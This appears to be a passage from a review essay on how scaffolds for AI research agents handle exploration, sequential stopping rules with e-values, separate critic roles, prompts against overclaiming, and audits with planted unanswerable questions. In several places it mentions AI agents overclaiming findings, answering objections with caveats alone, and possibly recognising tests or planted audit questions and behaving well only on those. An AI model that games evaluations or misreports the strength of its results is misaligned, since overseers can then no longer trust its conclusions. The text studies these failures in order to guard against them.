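Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to discover an equation with three inputs and one output. The output mostly changed smoothly but had a narrow peak that covered 7% of one input's range. The four starting measurements all missed the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the agent proposed equations and chose two more points to measure. Cang ran 32 trials with the peak in different places and compared the agents with two simple methods that used no equations.

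| How the points were chosen | Reached the peak's region | Found the right equation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 trials (59%) | 7 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 trials (3%) | 0 of 32 |
| At random | 82% (calculated) | Not applicable |
| Always in the middle of the widest gap | 32 of 32 trials (100%) | Not applicable |

The agents did worse than chance because they measured where their leading equations disagreed. These equations were smooth curves, since the scoring penalised any extra term that the data did not yet support. The curves agreed across the gap that hid the peak and differed mainly at one end of the range. GPT-6.1-Sol followed the disagreement more closely than Claude did, so it kept measuring near that end, even though the largest difference between its top three equations was typically only 0.68 times the random error in a single measurement.

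A measurement inside the gap seemed to have no value, because every equation on the list predicted the same result there. Only the catch-all hypothesis gives a reason to measure there, but it makes no specific prediction, so an agent can't use it to calculate the value of measuring. A pipeline therefore needs a rule that reserves part of the budget for unexplored regions, whatever the current explanations predict. For example, an agent studying why a model's rate of misbehavior fell might use some of its runs to test languages, tools or conversation lengths that none of its explanations mention.

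Exploration has to come early. Random choices in the first six rounds would have reached the peak's region 58% of the time, and measuring in the widest gap did so in 30 of 32 trials. Either method would have left six rounds to follow up. In a larger set of 64 trials, Claude found the right equation in all ten trials where it measured at least three positions across the peak, but in only one of the 22 where it measured one or two. Claude never found the right equation when the first strong signal came in the last three rounds.

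Cang recommends searching widely at first and then concentrating on anomalies, but did not test an agent that worked this way. The hospital that re-examined every injured child daily followed a similar principle, because the doctor checked the whole patient and not just the suspected injuries.

The number of measurements needed for exploration grows quickly with the number of inputs. Covering ten values of one input takes ten measurements, but covering every combination of ten values for six inputs takes a million. The gap-filling method succeeded partly because the input to search was already known. Exploration also can't reveal a cause that depends on something the agent never varies.

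### Stopping rules for repeated tests

An agent that keeps running tests will eventually get a positive result by luck. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If an agent runs ten independent tests for an effect that doesn't exist, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result.

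E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It works like the payout on a £1 bet that there is an effect, at odds that give no profit on average if there isn't one. The agent bets its whole payout on each new test, so its total is the product of the e-values. If there is no effect, the chance that £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can check its total after every test and stop as soon as it reaches £20, and its risk of a false positive is still at most 5%.

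Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER on this idea. It converts each p-value into an e-value with a formula that, in their worked example, amounts to:

e = 0.5 / √p

Suppose an agent runs three tests.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
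| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 12.5 |

The first two results are each significant by the usual standard, but the product of 12.5 is below the 20 needed at the 5% level, so the agent has to continue or leave the question open. A fourth p-value below about 0.098 would raise the product above 20, while a p-value of 1 would halve it to 6.25.

This caution makes the combined evidence look weaker than it would under Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, which would give these three tests a joint p-value of about 0.005. But Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent and that the agent decided in advance to run exactly three. Drug trials have the same problem when researchers look at results before the end, so they also need stopping rules that allow for repeated looks.

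The guarantee for e-values depends on three conditions:

1. If the main hypothesis of no effect is true, then every narrower hypothesis of no effect that the agent tests must also be true.
2. Each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen, so the agent has to choose a test before looking at the data for it.
3. The decision to stop must depend only on the results so far.

In POPPER, the agent that designs tests receives only the names and descriptions of the data tables, which enforces the second condition. For the first, another model rates how relevant each proposed test is and discards those it rates low.

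That condition is the hardest to meet. To test whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling molecule in the immune system, POPPER checked whether the gene's activity correlates across tissues with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. It got a p-value of 0.0088. But the activity of these genes can correlate simply because immune cells use them all, so the test could reject "no correlation" even if ZAP70 had no influence on interleukin-2.

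Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false positives by shuffling the data to destroy real relationships. With a permitted rate of 10%, POPPER's rate was between 8% and 10% on three sets of problems. It rose to between 13% and 34% without the relevance check, and to between 17% and 31% when Fisher's method replaced e-values. Shuffling also removes misleading correlations, such as those between genes that immune cells share, so the error rate could be higher on real data. The most common cause of the failures they analysed was a misread p-value, which no stopping rule can correct.

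POPPER detected only 58% to 64% of the real effects when limited to three or five tests per hypothesis. If it runs out of tests, the question remains open, because the effect may still exist.

Rejecting "no effect" also doesn't identify a mechanism. In the earlier example, an agent could become certain that the model misbehaved less after training without learning whether its disposition had changed or it had learned to recognise the test. To separate these explanations, the agent could use recognition as the null hypothesis. If the model would pass the disguised test with probability 0.9 if its disposition had changed and 0.2 if it had learned to recognise the original test, a pass gives an e-value of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. Two independent passes give 20.25, just above the 20 needed to reject recognition at the 5% level.

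Those two passes are much weaker evidence against a cause that nobody has listed. If such a cause would produce a pass half the time, as the example assumed, each pass gives an e-value of only 1.8, and the agent would need six in a row to exceed 20. Nobody can know that one half is the right figure. Huang and colleagues did not test POPPER on choosing between mechanisms, so this use of e-values is only a proposal.

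### Critics with a separate role

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests to distinguish them, Dr. Stewardship controls costs, and Dr. Checklist looks for errors. Dr. Challenger points out evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.

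*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) tested the system on 304 difficult published cases, in which it had to ask for each piece of information and decide when to stop. OpenAI's o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, with tests costing an average of $7,850 per patient. As a panel with no budget limit, it diagnosed 81.9% correctly, and the average cost fell to $4,735. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant for o3, but it was for most other models.

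These results don't show whether the challenger helped. The researchers compared versions with different budgets and numbers of panels, but never removed only Dr. Challenger. They credit it because, in cases they read, the panel often looked for contrary evidence, while o3 without the panel seemed to fix on its first impression. In their main example, a patient in hospital had drunk hand sanitiser, and Dr. Hypothesis, not Dr. Challenger, first suggested a poison.

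In another case, the panel suspected an immune disorder in a woman with breathlessness and swelling. Dr. Challenger pointed out that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition. The objection was useful, but the disease was already second on Dr. Hypothesis's list. After a blood test came back normal, the panel moved it to first.

None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. A critic that always suggests another rare disease might do well on these cases but badly in an ordinary clinic.

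*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) tested a critic separately, in a system that diagnoses problems by asking questions. Across 100 cases, the diagnoses were worse without the critic. Removing the structured investigation lowered the score most, from 79.2 to 72.8, so removing the critic lowered it by no more than about six points.

Assigning somebody to disagree doesn't guarantee a serious objection. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people playing devil's advocate made superficial arguments because they didn't believe what they were arguing. An AI critic can be superficial too. In one run that Fei and colleagues examined, an agent took its hypothesis from a source paper and listed rival explanations. In its self-review, the agent then questioned only a step in the argument after the hypothesis, but the work still received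 full marks.

A critic might do better if it had to list its own hypotheses from the data before seeing the agent's explanation. Reading the agent's conclusion first could mislead the critic, as wrong suggestions misled residents in Staal's experiment. The critic should also be able to block a report. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied answered many sound objections by adding caveats. A scaffold could instead require the agent to respond to each serious objection by running a new experiment, withdrawing the claim or marking the question as open. Both ideas still need testing.

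### Prompts against overclaiming

Asking an agent to criticise itself is cheaper than running a separate critic. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used self-criticism in Station, an environment where six agents run experiments and read one another's papers. Every 50 rounds, an agent must pause and review its own work as an outside expert would. GPT-5.5 writes all of these reviews, whichever model the agent normally uses.

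The system picks one of 11 prompts at random for each review. With the prompt on overclaiming, the reviewer checks whether the agent declared that "an entire method class is ineffective based on only a specific run", and whether it tuned the method before giving up. Kirgis's detector agent made this mistake.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed both the reviews and a supervisor agent that kept other agents from changing direction too soon. The share of a published paper's findings that the agents rediscovered fell from 76% to 58% on one task, with three runs in each condition. Because both were removed together, the drop doesn't show whether the reviews alone helped, or whether any single prompt did. If all 11 prompts were equally likely, an agent that had three reviews would have about a one in four chance of seeing the prompt about overclaiming.

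The score also did not measure overclaiming, because it counted the known findings that appeared in the final report with supporting evidence and subtracted nothing for other claims that were false. An agent that overclaimed less could have got the same score.

### Reports that name the missing evidence

A carelessly written final report can leave out the uncertainty that earlier checks preserved. Station's report-writing agent had instructions to distinguish uncertain claims from well-supported ones, but also to present the strongest findings "confidently without unnecessary hedging".

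One of Station's findings shows why readers need more than a confident summary. A language model can pick up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on number sequences written by a model that has it. Station's agents found that this worked best when the trained part of the model was medium-sized, and human researchers reported the same pattern around the same time. Du and Chung note that the pattern disappeared in later work that used enough data and tuned the learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model) separately for each size. The agreement between the two groups did not reveal the problem, but readers would have known what to check if a report had named the missing experiment.

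A pipeline could require the agent to list, for every explanation, the rival explanations that remain, the evidence that would separate them, and the reason it did not collect that evidence. Writing this list before the results arrive, as in the frozen papers of Anthropic's alignment runs, would stop the agent from choosing only rivals that the data had already ruled out. The agent could then update the list but not delete entries. Ely and colleagues recommend writing "not yet diagnosed" in a patient's record for the same reason, to keep the question open until the evidence settles it.

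*JustDiag!* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing industrial faults that can leave a diagnosis unresolved when the evidence doesn't justify a definite answer. The evaluation covered 66 real incidents, but tests of the system's separate parts covered only ten, too few to show what each part contributes.

Agents could satisfy such a requirement with empty phrases like "more data would help", and Bi and colleagues' model often failed to name specific missing evidence. A second agent could check whether the evidence is actually missing and whether any possible result would change the conclusion. If both are true and money remains, the pipeline could run the experiment instead of publishing the caveat.

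### Audits with questions that have no answer yet

None of these checks shows how often a pipeline closes questions that it should leave open. An auditor could measure this by planting test questions in the agent's ordinary work, some that the available evidence can settle and similar ones that it can't. Clinical laboratories already do something similar when they analyse samples whose contents an outside body knows.

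The auditor would count false closures, which are definite answers to undetermined questions, and needless refusals, which are failures to answer questions that the evidence settles.

To be unanswerable for a research agent, a question must remain undetermined even after every experiment the agent could run. One way to do this is to build a simulated system in which two mechanisms produce identical results in all the available experiments. The matching answerable question would add one experiment that distinguishes the mechanisms. The two questions should otherwise look the same, because agents can learn to use superficial clues, as Bi and colleagues' model apparently did.

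The two rates would help people interpret the pipeline's conclusions. Suppose it gives a definite answer to 90% of the questions that the evidence settles and 30% of those that it doesn't. If the evidence settles half of the real questions, then 75% of the pipeline's definite answers concern such questions (0.45 divided by 0.60). If the evidence settles only a fifth, the figure falls to 43% (0.18 divided by 0.42). The same pipeline therefore deserves less trust in a field where the evidence can't yet settle most questions.

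An audit also needs enough questions. If a pipeline makes no false closures on 30 undetermined questions, its true rate could still be almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 such questions with no false closures.

Bi and colleagues' case files and Min and colleagues' matched pairs show that auditors can construct such questions for models that read existing evidence. Extending the method to agents that run their own experiments is still a proposal. Agents might recognise the planted questions and be cautious only with those. Training on the questions could also teach agents to refuse too often. The planted questions can contain only uncertainties that the auditor understands, whereas a real study may rest on an assumption nobody has thought to doubt.

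### How much can a scaffold change?

Most of these checks belong to the scaffold, but one prominent result suggests that the choice of scaffold has little effect on whether agents succeed. Ríos-García and colleagues modeled their agents' success statistically and found that the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation, compared with 41.4% for the language model's reasoning ability. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair the agents' reasoning, and that developers will have to train models to reason better.

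But the researchers compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model called its tools. Neither was built to keep rival hypotheses open, control false positives or supply a critic, so the small difference between them doesn't rule out a larger effect from a very different scaffold. The researchers also analysed reasoning in detail with only one of the two, so we can't tell from their figures whether the other changed how often the model ignored evidence.

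The 1.5% also concerns task success, not calibration. A scaffold that led an agent to leave a question open instead of answering it wrongly would make the agent's conclusions more trustworthy without changing the number of successes.

Other results suggest that scaffolds can make a large difference. MAI-DxO raised diagnostic accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, without changing the models. POPPER's relevance check cut false positives from 34% to 8% on one of its problem sets.

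The checks still depend on a model that can carry them out. When Takahara and Mizoguchi gave their protocol to the older GPT-4.1, one run registered three hypotheses and performed computations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses. With all of POPPER's checks in place, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the false positive rate on that same set of problems from 8% to 78%.
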